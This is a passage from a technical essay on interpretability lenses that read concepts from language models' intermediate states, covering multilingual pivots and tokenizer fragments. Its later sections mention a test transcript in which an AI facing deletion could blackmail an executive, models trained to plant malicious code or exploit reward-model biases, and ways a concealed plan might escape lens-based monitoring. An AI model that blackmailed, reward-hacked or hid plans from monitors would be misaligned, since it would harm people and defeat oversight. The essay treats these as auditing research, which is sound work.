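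The tuned lens does badly here for the same reason that it predicts the output well. Its training minimises the divergence from the model's final prediction, which gives "Mars" almost no probability. Suppose a lens at a middle layer gave "Mars" a probability of one half and divided the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the final prediction. Each of those tokens would then have about half its final probability, and KL(final || lens) would be about log 2, or 0.69. Training would adjust the lens to remove this divergence. A perfectly trained tuned lens would give the final prediction at every layer, so it would show an intermediate concept only if the model was also about to say it.

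Real tuned lenses fall short of this, so some concepts still appear in their output. Gurnee and colleagues found "Mars", "big" and "nine" ranked below the output tokens in some layers. In their account, the lens detects from early states what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind. This would also explain why it recovered almost nothing on two sets of prompts. At the position they read, the next token was a full stop in the association prompts and a line break in the poetry prompts, and a lens biased toward the next token will show only that token.

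The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward, but the model may not have computed the answer by then. The state may encode only that the question is about a colour, or a planet, and the lens's trained map may supply the rest. Even the untrained logit lens is better for finding out what the model has computed by a given layer.

### Removing and exchanging concepts

To test whether the model uses the intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the direction that each lens assigns to that concept's token. They removed the part of the state along that direction and measured the change in the model's output distribution using KL divergence. On multihop prompts, removing J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

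An ablation can show that a direction matters, but the output could also change because the ablation damaged the state in some general way. Exchanging two concepts is a stricter test because the output should change to a particular new answer. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and the state is (3, 0.5, 2). The exchange swaps the amounts of "spider" and "ant", giving (0.5, 3, 2), and leaves the third number, which stands for everything else in the state, unchanged. Real directions aren't at right angles, so the method first solves for the two amounts that together fit the state best.

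Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top token in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same swap along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often in all three models.

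If the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction some of that for "6", exchanging them would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the concepts with exchanging the answers themselves, at different depths. Exchanging the concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which is hard to explain if both interventions work through the answer. This is also a reason to doubt that an early "red" in the tuned lens reflects an answer the model has already computed.

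In another experiment, the same exchange of directions, "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But only 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded across countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the exchange. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout. Countries worked best and number words worst, so showing that the model uses the direction for "France" doesn't establish that it uses the one for "seven".

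Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept, such as China, without using any lens. They averaged states from prompts that imply the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all concepts. A combination of 25 J-lens directions accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance in such a direction, yet swapping that part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they also held the relevant J-lens components fixed. Most of what distinguishes a state about China from other states therefore lies outside the lens's directions and has little influence on these answers.

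*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it contrasts the logit and tuned lenses with the J-lens and classes them mainly as decoding tools of little use for interventions. An intervention with half the effect of a J-lens ablation is still useful, and Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Li and colleagues redirected a model's answers by editing its states along directions decoded with the logit lens.

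All the Claude results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that it can read what its models compute. Outside researchers can't repeat them because they don't have the models' weights. Anthropic released its code and evaluation prompts, and invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. Outside researchers have therefore partly checked the general method, but not the exact success rates for Claude.

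### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

The same decoded token can appear in several tasks even though the model uses what it represents in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 various tasks about passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top J-lens tokens in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal states at the tokens of the question. Asked to name the language, the model now said "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages.

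The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the "Spanish" that the lens finds at the question. But the exchange affected only the question, so the model could presumably still draw on the passage itself. Whether a model can write Spanish without representing which language it is writing therefore remains untested.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and number tokens appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. An audit that relied only on readouts would have missed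 the count while the model was using it to format text.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, describe a case from outside Anthropic in which a model still encodes a number after it has stopped using it. They trained a three-layer model to do arithmetic in six extra positions, which hold vectors instead of written steps. In the simplest version, the model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, keeps the remainder after division by 50, then does the same with that result and the third number. From 4, 9 and 3, it should get 37 and then 12. The logit lens found the intermediate number (37 in this example) at all six positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

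They then changed the second input, which makes the answer wrong, and restored states from the original run one at a time. Restoring the first extra position recovered the right answer in about 80 percent of cases, and restoring the second did so in about 70 percent at the earlier layers. Restoring the third or any later position never did. In a separate test, they blocked the answer's access to all but one of the places where it could read the intermediate result. Leaving any one of the first four extra positions accessible preserved most of the accuracy. The third and fourth can therefore supply the result when the others are blocked. They found no role for the fifth and sixth in either test, although the lens decodes the number there too.

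Liang and Pan trained this tiny model for a single task, so we can't infer anything about Claude from the exact positions. But the study shows how easily someone could mistake a stored copy for a working step, and how two causal tests can give conflicting results about which copies matter.

### English tokens on the way to Chinese

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns models that work in several languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The paper used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English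 translations, so the lens gave the probability of each word directly.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither "flower" nor the Chinese "花" had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and fell, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained no English words, and the model did not need to produce any.

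Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final Chinese output would "optimize away" the English tokens they wanted to study. Two years later, the comparisons on Claude confirmed this concern.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested open-ended text instead of single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens's readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27b, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not first appear as English words.

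English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in the readouts, while those of prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose meaningful words in a representation close to English and handle grammatical words in the language of the text. Part of the contrast may come from the way they counted. The French word "lac" means "lake", but "du" can correspond to "of the", "some" or nothing at all, depending on the sentence. Conversely, a word spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, can be counted as English even when the readout reflects the Dutch word. Schut and colleagues mark the share of such words separately.

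Trinley and colleagues tested whether a more balanced mix of training languages changes which languages appear in the readouts. They compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama 3.1-8B and a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese. In translation from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1's readouts were mostly English until the last layers. Aya's included several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese dominated most layers. Over 54 translation tasks, Aya's pattern differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages they tracked, and the output language affected the readouts more than the input language did.

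These results suggest that English has no special status beyond its share of the training text. They are weaker evidence about an internal pivot language. In translation from English, an English readout may reflect the word the model has just read. The Japanese tokens don't have to mean that Aya is processing anything in Japanese, either. If their rows in W_U resemble those of related Chinese tokens, the Japanese tokens will rise along with the Chinese ones, just as "the" rose in the toy model without any layer promoting it. Trinley and colleagues report what the lens decoded but didn't alter the decoded states to see whether the translation would change.

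### An English word or a shared concept

When a model translates from French to Chinese, the logit lens can decode the English word "flower" from its intermediate layers. The model may first find the English word and then translate it into Chinese. Or it may represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language, and the lens shows "flower" because its row of W_U is the nearest.

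A model with two tokens shows that the second possibility can occur. The first number of its state represents language, negative for English and positive for Chinese, and the second number represents the concept of a flower. The row for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8) and the row for "花" is (0.8, 0.6), so the English row is closer to the pure concept.

| State | Logits of "flower", "花" | Probabilities of "flower", "花" |
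|---|---|---|
| (0, 5): concept only | 4, 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| (2, 5): after a layer adds Chinese | 2.8, 4.6 | 0.14, 0.86 |

The readout changes from English to Chinese, though the state never contained anything English. Wendler and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They suppose that heavy exposure to English in training moved the model's concepts closer to English tokens, so the model works in concepts "biased toward English" rather than in English words.

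Their main evidence is a quantity they call token energy, which measures how closely a state aligns with the rows of W_U in general. They take the average squared cosine between the state and all the rows, then divide it by the same average for a typical row. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the square root of this ratio stayed around 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent just as the readout switched to Chinese. So while "flower" was the top token, the state consisted largely of content that the logit lens can't show.

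This rules out the simplest version of an English step, in which a middle state is little more than the output vector of an English word. A subtler version remains possible, because a state that represented the English word "flower" along with the prompt's context, the target language and much else would also have low token energy.

The vocabulary also affects what a lens can show. When the task was only to repeat a word, English still came first for most languages, but Chinese rose together with English or faster. Wendler and colleagues note that all their Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. A concept can't appear as a Russian word if that word has no token of its own, so some of the apparent preference for English may come from the tokenizer.

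Schut and colleagues offer causal evidence that English plays a stronger role. They steered the models by adding a vector to the states during a run. To push a text towards love, for example, they would add the difference between the states for "love" and "hate". They computed such vectors from sentences in five languages and counted a success when the output was coherent and contained the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language of the output. They argue that if concepts were truly independent of language, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

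That inference isn't safe, because a model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more accurately, so averages over them may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all languages share. The steering vectors for the same concept in different languages had fairly high cosine similarities, though each also had a language-specific part. In another experiment, Schut and colleagues mixed the states of the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. The answers generally stayed about as accurate as those from the two unmixed states, but their language changed, with a tendency towards English. This result fits better with a shared concept combined with information about the language than with an English sentence that the model later translates.

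The experiments on Claude also suggest that concept and language are separable. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". In another experiment, which changed the concept but not the language, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of "small". The J-lens showed English "big" and "bigger", as well as the word "Chinese". When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". The model therefore uses the directions that the lens labels with English words, so the English words are not just a bias of the readout.

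But the model's use of these directions doesn't show which language they belong to, if any. A direction that stood for largeness in general would get the label "big" if that were its nearest token, and swapping it would change the Chinese answer in the same way. Schut and colleagues note that studies by Dumas and colleagues and by Brinkmann and colleagues found concepts and grammatical features that models share across languages. They suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses, since a model can hold several representations of a concept and rely on only one when it writes. The studies also use different tasks, and a prompt with a single right answer may call on different parts of the model than an open-ended sentence does.

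On balance, the evidence fits shared concepts that lie closer to English better than it fits a literal translation through English words. A sharper test would use words with different meanings but the same English translation, such as French "léger" (not heavy) and "clair" (not dark), which can both translate as "light". A model that replaced either with "light" and then translated that into Chinese would lose the difference, and should sometimes choose the wrong Chinese word. A model that used shared concepts would keep the two meanings distinct, even if "light" were the nearest token to both. However, a model that translated through English might still choose correctly, because its later layers can use attention to recover the meaning from the French word.

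## Why a first fragment does not identify a word

The token "light" is a whole word, though it could stand for either of two French words. Many entries in a readout are only the beginning of a word. Every lens ends with W_U, which scores single tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits can appear at best as its first fragment. Other words usually begin with the same fragment, and the readout doesn't show which one the model is about to write or which one an intermediate state represents.

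The J-lens and the tuned lens correct the state before it reaches W_U, so they have the same limit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit for the J-lens in a model with RMSNorm, where the logit of a token w is

logit(w) = d_l(w) · h_l / r, with d_l(w) = J_lᵀ · (gain × row of W_U for w)

J_lᵀ is J_l with rows and columns exchanged, and r is the scale of J_l · h_l. Because r is the same for all tokens, the ranking depends only on the directions d_l(w), each of which is computed from a row of W_U. If the tokenizer splits "Harvard", the word has no row in W_U and therefore no direction.

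### The likeliest word may rank second

Suppose an invented tokenizer splits "Harvard", "Harry" and "Harbor" after "Har" but has a single token for "Yale". (We ignore leading spaces for now.) Three models read "The next chapter is about" and give the next word these probabilities, with the remaining 0.10 going to words that start with other tokens:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
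| Harvard | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Harry | 0.15 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Harbor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Yale | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Token "Har" in the readout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three models give the same readout, with "Har" at 0.50 and "Yale" at 0.40. But the most likely word is "Yale" in model A, "Harvard" in model B and "Harry" in model C.

The readout is right about the next token, but it is a mistake to treat the top token as a guess at the most likely word. If the software always picks the top token, model A writes "Har" and then "vard", even though it gives "Yale" a higher probability as a word than "Harvard".

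To get from the fragment to the word, we need a second factor:

P(Harvard) = P(Har) · P(vard | Har)

In model A this is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, and in model C it is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02. The model computes the second factor only in another forward pass, which has "Har" in its input and ends in a new final state. Multiplying the first state by W_U's row for "vard" gives the score of "vard" as the token directly after "about", which is a different quantity and normally very low.

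One extra pass is enough to tell "Harvard", "Harry" and "Harbor" apart, because all three start with the fragment "Har". Candidates with other first fragments each need their own pass, and a four-token word needs three extra passes. The same problem prevents a simple extension of the J-lens to longer words. Gurnee and colleagues explain that computing how a state affects the probability of such a word requires sampling its first tokens.

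A first fragment can still rule words out. No word that begins with "Har" can be more probable than "Har", so if "Har" had a final probability of 0.02, "Harvard" could have at most 0.02. This assumes the model always splits the word as its tokenizer does. Other splits can spell the same word, as *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) notes, and a model may give some probability to "H" followed by "arvard". Training uses the standard split almost exclusively, so this share is probably small.

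The sum over words is exact only for the final output, where 0.50 is the total probability of everything the model might write that begins with "Har". At a middle layer, the lens may also give "Har" 0.50, but this number comes from the product of the state with a single row of the unembedding matrix, not from adding up amounts that the state assigns to "Harvard", "Harry" and "Harbor". It can be high because that row resembles the row of some other token. If we appended "Har" to the text, applied the lens at the same layer of the new position and multiplied each resulting probability by 0.50, the products would again add up to 0.50, but they would describe a hypothetical model that stops at that layer. So a low score for "Har" at a middle layer doesn't rule out "Harvard" either.

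### Whole words that are also fragments

In a real vocabulary, a token that looks like a complete word, such as "Yale" above, may be the start of a longer one. Most tokenizers attach the space to the word after it, so a reader can't tell whether a word has ended until the next token. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives the example of "I was a mat", where " mat" may be a floor covering or the first fragment of "matron".

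Suppose " mat" has a probability of 0.10 and "ron" follows it 90% of the time. Multiplying token probabilities gives 0.10 for the word "mat" and 0.09 for "matron", a total of 0.19, but the model assigns only 0.10 to all text that starts with " mat". The paper proves that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. The correct probability for the word "mat" is 0.01, and calculating it requires the model's prediction at the next position.

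The error also affects the following word. In "I was a mat in", the word "in" gets a low probability because "ron", which would complete "matron", is very likely after "mat". Some of the improbability of "mat" is therefore assigned to "in". The paper corrects this by counting the space after a word as part of that word.

Tokenizers that mark the end of a word, as in the sample program by Sennrich and colleagues, avoid this problem. They use different tokens for "mat" with an end mark and "mat" as the start of "matron", so the product of the token probabilities can serve as the word's probability. A reader of the lens would then know which entries are complete words, but "Har" without an end mark could still be the start of "Harvard" or "Harry".

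### One word under several spellings

The opposite problem occurs when several tokens each represent the same word. Suppose a middle layer gives "Oxford" a probability of 0.30, " Yale" with a leading space 0.25, "Yale" without one 0.15, and "YALE" 0.05. "Oxford" ranks first, although the three forms of "Yale" total 0.45.

The preceding text usually determines which form of a word the model outputs. After an opening quotation mark, for example, the next word has no leading space. In an intermediate state the form may still be undetermined, and the J-lens averages over later positions, where any of the forms might fit. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the top tokens for a direction in Sonnet 4.5's states that responds to numerical limits include "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím". A reader can see that these belong together, but a program that checks only whether "limit" has a high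 enough score would miss the other three.

A related problem was already known for final outputs. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model divides its probability among all the strings that express an answer, such as "computer" and "PC". If a multiple-choice question offers only "computer", the probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count toward it, and a wrong option may score higher. They corrected for this by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task, regardless of the specific question.

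*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that the top option can't change if the probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even adding all of that probability to the second option would not put it first. The same rule applies to readouts. If "Yale" has 0.60, "Oxford" has 0.30 and all other tokens share 0.10, counting every other token as a spelling of "Oxford" would raise its total only to 0.40.

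The rule rarely helps at early layers. In the largest Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues found that the readouts of the first 40 layers had an entropy of about 14 bits. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and it would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. Any two candidates together therefore have very little of the probability. From layer 41 to layer 70 the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, so the rule is more likely to apply there.

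Some spellings of a word have no token of their own, so their probabilities can't simply be added up. A tokenizer with a token for "Yale" may split "yale" into "y" and "ale", and counting "y" would include probability that belongs to "yellow" and "year". In their study of English readouts in Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues added the probabilities of every token that could begin the right word, with or without a leading space. For "flower" these include "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", so the total can also include probability that belongs to "fire" or "flag".

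For Chinese characters, they also included the first byte of the character's encoding. The byte they give for "花" (flower), E8 in hexadecimal, begins 4,096 different characters. The error is probably small when a word has its own token, because the tokenizer then never splits that word in ordinary text, and the model is unlikely to predict "f" when it is about to write "flower". The error could be larger for words without their own token.

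Trinley and colleagues add up the scores of synonyms as well as spellings, and set a threshold of 0.1 partly to reduce false matches. The threshold removes weak matches, but a fragment with a strong score may still belong to a word other than the intended one.

Adding up spellings also assumes that a model treats them as the same word. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that models often don't. Pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space were a main source of failures in its tests. The paper infers that the vectors of such pairs are too far apart for the model to recognise them as equivalent. If so, a state could favour one form for reasons unrelated to spelling in the current text, and the total would not show this.

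### "black", "phot" and "beeth"

These faults occur in practice. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a test transcript in which an AI system learns from an email that it is about to be wiped. The system could blackmail an executive over his affair. "Blackmail" is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, and the top entries of the readout at the position they examined included the fragments "black" and "ext". "Ext" presumably comes from "extortion", but it could also begin "external" or "extra".

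A reader who knows the transcript will easily complete "black" to "blackmail". That completion is weak evidence, because the reader gets the word from the transcript and not from the readout. Someone who saw only the list might think of the colour. The two fragments together are more informative than either alone, since few topics involve both, but the lens doesn't show that they belong to the same idea.

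On another prompt, the model had to work out "photosynthesis" as an intermediate concept, and the J-lens showed "phot" at best. Many words begin with "phot", but fewer may be candidates, because a tokenizer that stores "photo" and "photograph" whole would not normally split them after "phot". An analyst who has the tokenizer can run a word list through it and keep the words it splits there. This would leave fewer candidates, though seldom just one.

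Phrases can have the same problem even when each word is a single token. The idea of a prompt injection appears in the J-lens as "prompt" and "injection", two separate entries in a list that may contain dozens more. The reader has to notice that they form a technical term and that the injection has nothing to do with medicine.

Besides being ambiguous, a first fragment may not work as a substitute for the whole word in an experiment. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the nationality of a composer identified only by two of his ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it correctly answered "Russian". They tried to change the answer to "German" by exchanging the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven". This failed, as did the reverse exchange on a prompt about Beethoven. Both exchanges worked when they used directions for the whole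 names, built by a method called the template lens.

Hardly any word other than "Beethoven" begins with "beeth", so a reader who saw this fragment could name the composer. The exchange still failed, apparently because the model's representation of Beethoven doesn't lie along the direction that makes it say "beeth". The representation is useful whenever the composer matters, while the "beeth" direction is useful only when the name is about to come up. So even a fragment that identifies its word perfectly may be a poor proxy for the concept, and may rank low in the readout while the model is using the concept.

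Gurnee and colleagues expect that this explains some of the failed exchanges in their other experiments. Those failures mostly occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly active. The model may have represented the concept strongly, but along a direction that doesn't match any single token.

### The test by word length

To measure how much the length of a word matters, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 126 prompts that each require an unspoken intermediate concept whose name is one to four tokens long. They counted how often the concept appeared in the top ten entries of the readout. A second test used 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones, and counted how often swapping the two changed the model's answer to the one that fit the replacement.

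The J-lens found single-token concepts well, but as the names grew longer, its success fell sharply and its exchanges failed much more often. The template lens did about equally well at every length in both tests.

This comparison matters because long words tend to be rarer than short ones, and a model may know less about what they refer to. If the model hadn't worked out the longer concepts, the template lens would have failed on them too. Its steady success suggests that the concepts were in the states and that the J-lens had no adequate direction for them. The two lenses performed similarly on single-token concepts, so the template lens isn't simply better overall.

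The absolute rates are harder to compare, because the template lens ranks a fixed list of whole words while the J-lens ranks the model's entire vocabulary, including fragments. A word can reach the top ten of a shorter list more easily. But each lens ranks the same list for short and long words, so list size can't explain why one lens does worse on longer words and the other doesn't.

Averaging the J-lens scores of all the tokens in a word did not help. The J-lens takes later positions into account, so it could in principle detect that "vard" will follow. It probably fails to do so because a state about Harvard makes "vard" more probable almost only right after "Har". The J-lens averages over ordinary text, where "Har" is rare, so the effect nearly disappears. Later fragments are also often common endings such as "ing" or "er", whose scores depend mostly on other words. Averaging a word's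 token scores therefore combines one weak signal with several that have little to do with the concept.

The test didn't include the logit lens. It would probably do no better, because it uses the same rows of W_U and, unlike the J-lens, doesn't take later positions into account. But nobody has measured how steeply its success falls with length on these prompts.

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

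Fragments can also appear in a script that is neither in the prompt nor in the output. *The Latin Substrate* examined models as they transliterated words, or wrote the same sounds in a different script. In one example, Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" ("kaduva" in Latin letters) into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens shows "ka", "adu" and "va" at successive positions, before the Devanagari characters for these sounds replace them. When the model converts the Hindi word for "rain" ("barish") into Cyrillic, the lens shows "bar" and "ari".

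None of these fragments would be much evidence on its own. "Bar" is an English word for a place that serves drinks, and "va" occurs in words of many languages. The example is convincing because three fragments in a row match the sounds of the right word. Each comes from a different position, after the model has written the preceding characters. The match isn't exact, since the fragments spell "kaaduva" and "barari". The lens can only show tokens in the model's vocabulary, and "adu" may be the nearest one available for the sound in the middle.

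The study measured how common this is by counting the steps at which a Latin-letter fragment of the target word ranked first with a probability above 0.1. If the model writes a word in four steps and a layer shows such a fragment at two of them, that layer scores 0.5. Each average score covered about 130 words. In five models from the Llama and Aya families, these fragments appeared regularly in the upper layers for all the target scripts, whether the source words were Malayalam or Greek. The rates were higher than those an earlier study by Saji and colleagues found for translating words, repeating them or filling gaps.

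Some of these matches may be accidental, because shorter fragments occur in more words. Counting how often fragments of an unrelated word appear in the same readouts would show how many matches arise by chance.

The tokenizer also affects the result. Llama-2's tokenizer has a token for each Devanagari character, which is why the study used that model for its illustrations. Llama 3's tokenizer splits these characters into bytes, so a Latin token can stand for a whole syllable while a Devanagari token may stand for only part of a character. In such a model, the lens may be able to show a sound readably only in Latin letters. The pattern also occurs in Llama-2-13B, so splitting characters into bytes can't fully explain it.

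*The Latin Substrate* treats the readouts only as evidence of what the lens can decode, and tests causes separately. It found that a few late attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B control which script the model writes. The study took the outputs of five of these heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari and inserted them into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. When the outputs were inserted at every step, the model wrote Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. When they were inserted only at the first step, it did so for 36 percent. In the opposite direction, the rates were 77 and 4 percent.

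Setting the outputs of the top ten heads to zero turned 20 percent of the Devanagari answers into Latin script, but never turned Latin answers into Devanagari. This fits the study's view that Latin script is the model's default. But the intervention changed the choice of script, and doesn't show whether the model needs "ka" as a step toward the Devanagari character. Showing that would require removing the direction for "ka" at the middle layers and checking whether the transliteration fails.

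### Choosing words that fit the vocabulary

Most researchers avoid fragments. Wendler and colleagues started with single-token Chinese words that had single-token English translations. They then used an online service to translate the words into German, French and Russian, but many of those translations had several tokens.

For these languages, they discarded every word that shares its first token with its English equivalent. For example, Llama-2 splits both "photograph" and its French counterpart "photographier" after "photo", so a high score for "photo" would fit either language. After this and a check for translation errors, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words remained for the repetition task. French probably lost so many because it shares much of its vocabulary with English, while Russian words written in Cyrillic can't share a first token with English ones.

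Discarding words that look alike in both languages is a sound way to keep the languages apart, but the result then doesn't cover the words for which a model could most easily use one representation for both. The Chinese words that remain are mostly common nouns. Wendler and colleagues list analyses beyond single tokens as future work.

Some languages have almost no single-token words to select from. Only one of the 99 Estonian words in the same study was a single token. When the model had to repeat an Estonian word, Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers, as Chinese had done. This is evidence against the idea that languages with few whole-word tokens must show up as English first. However, the result is less clear than the one for Chinese, because the Estonian scores add up all the tokens that can begin a word, and short fragments in Latin letters may begin words in many languages.

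*Inside the LLM Word Factory* restricts its words for a different reason. It artificially splits words like "table" and compares the resulting state with the state for the intact word. It has to exclude words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact version. But the model could have learned to process the two kinds of word differently, because during training "table" appears many times as one token and almost never as " ta" and "ble", whereas a name like "Harvard", if the tokenizer splits it, appears only in pieces.

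The same restriction applies to most comparisons between lenses. All six sets of prompts on which the J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens use single-token concepts, so they measure only how often a lens finds concepts that one token can name. If half the concepts that matter in some application had no single-token name, a lens that found 80 percent of the others would find only about 40 percent of the total, not counting lucky guesses from fragments. Gurnee and colleagues point out that many of the concepts a model represents have no such name, so their share is unlikely to be negligible.

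The proportion also varies between models. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, a forum post on what the J-lens shows about a model's methods, reports more interesting concepts in Alibaba's Qwen models. It attributes this to the many informative tokens there that are Chinese, since a Chinese token of one or two characters can express what takes several tokens in English. This is an impression from selected cases, not a measurement. If it is right, an auditor could see more in Qwen than in another model that represents the same concepts, simply because of Qwen's vocabulary.

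### Searching a readout for a plan

An auditor checking whether a model is planning something harmful mainly risks missing a plan whose key concept has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such a plan may not show up clearly in a J-lens readout even if the model represents it. This is one reason they don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

Gurnee and colleagues' successful audits don't show how large the risk is. The J-lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of its reward model. Each of these revealing words had its own token. "Blackmail" did not, but in that case the auditors already knew what the transcript was about. A concealed plan that produced only fragments might have looked like one of the unreadable lists that Gurnee and colleagues found at some positions.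 They don't know whether those lists are noise or concepts without a single-token name.

Automated searches depend even more on the vocabulary. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) sums the J-lens probabilities of the tokens in a fixed list, which it calls a bucket, and measures how well this total separates cases with a given behaviour from cases without it. Summing makes the search less sensitive to spelling if the list includes each form, but every item has to be a single token. Suppose an auditor wants to include "honeypot", a word for a trap set to test someone, and the tokenizer splits it after "honey". The auditor must then either miss the concept or add "honey", which would also count recipes that contain honey.

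The score therefore depends on who wrote the list and which tokenizer they wrote it for. A list that works on one model can lose words on another whose tokenizer splits them into fragments. An auditor can check for this in advance by running every form of each word through the tokenizer, then applying the lens to a few prompts that are certain to involve the concept. If "blackmail" doesn't appear in the readout for a text about blackmail, its absence from other readouts doesn't show that the concept is absent there.

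## How the model rebuilds a word from its pieces

A lens scores tokens as continuations of the text, not as names for what the model has just read, so it may not show "blackmail" at the point where the model reads that word. The early layers may combine the word's fragments into one representation, a process known as detokenisation, without the word ever appearing in a readout.

### The readouts at " Har" and "vard"

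In "She studied at Harvard", " Har" is the token at position 4 and "vard" is the token at position 5. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at " Har" contains no information from "vard". At most it contains a guess based on the fragment and the words before it. Sometimes the guess is safe. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may already recognise the Eiffel Tower after "The", " E" and "iff". But "Space" could be the start of "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "space station".

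The table shows what to expect at the two positions. The entries in the last column are illustrations, not measurements.

| Position | What the state may encode | What the lens scores | Likely top entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Har" | A name that begins with "Har", probably a university | Tokens that could follow " Har" | "vard", "row" |
| "vard" | Harvard University | Tokens that could follow "Harvard" | " University", " and", a comma |

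Neither readout will necessarily show "Harvard", because the word has no row in W_U. Even if it had one, the row would hardly help at "vard", because it would score "Harvard" as the token after "Harvard", and few texts repeat a name immediately. The J-lens also takes later positions into account, so it might show " Har" if the name is likely to come up again, but this is only a fragment of the word.

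The continuations can nevertheless show whether the model has recognised a word. In an example from Llama-2-7B, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* artificially splits "advanced" in two ways. After " ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions closely match those after the intact word and include "technology". After " advance" and "d", they include "raft" and "iet", so the model has apparently treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

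### Words and shuffled nonwords

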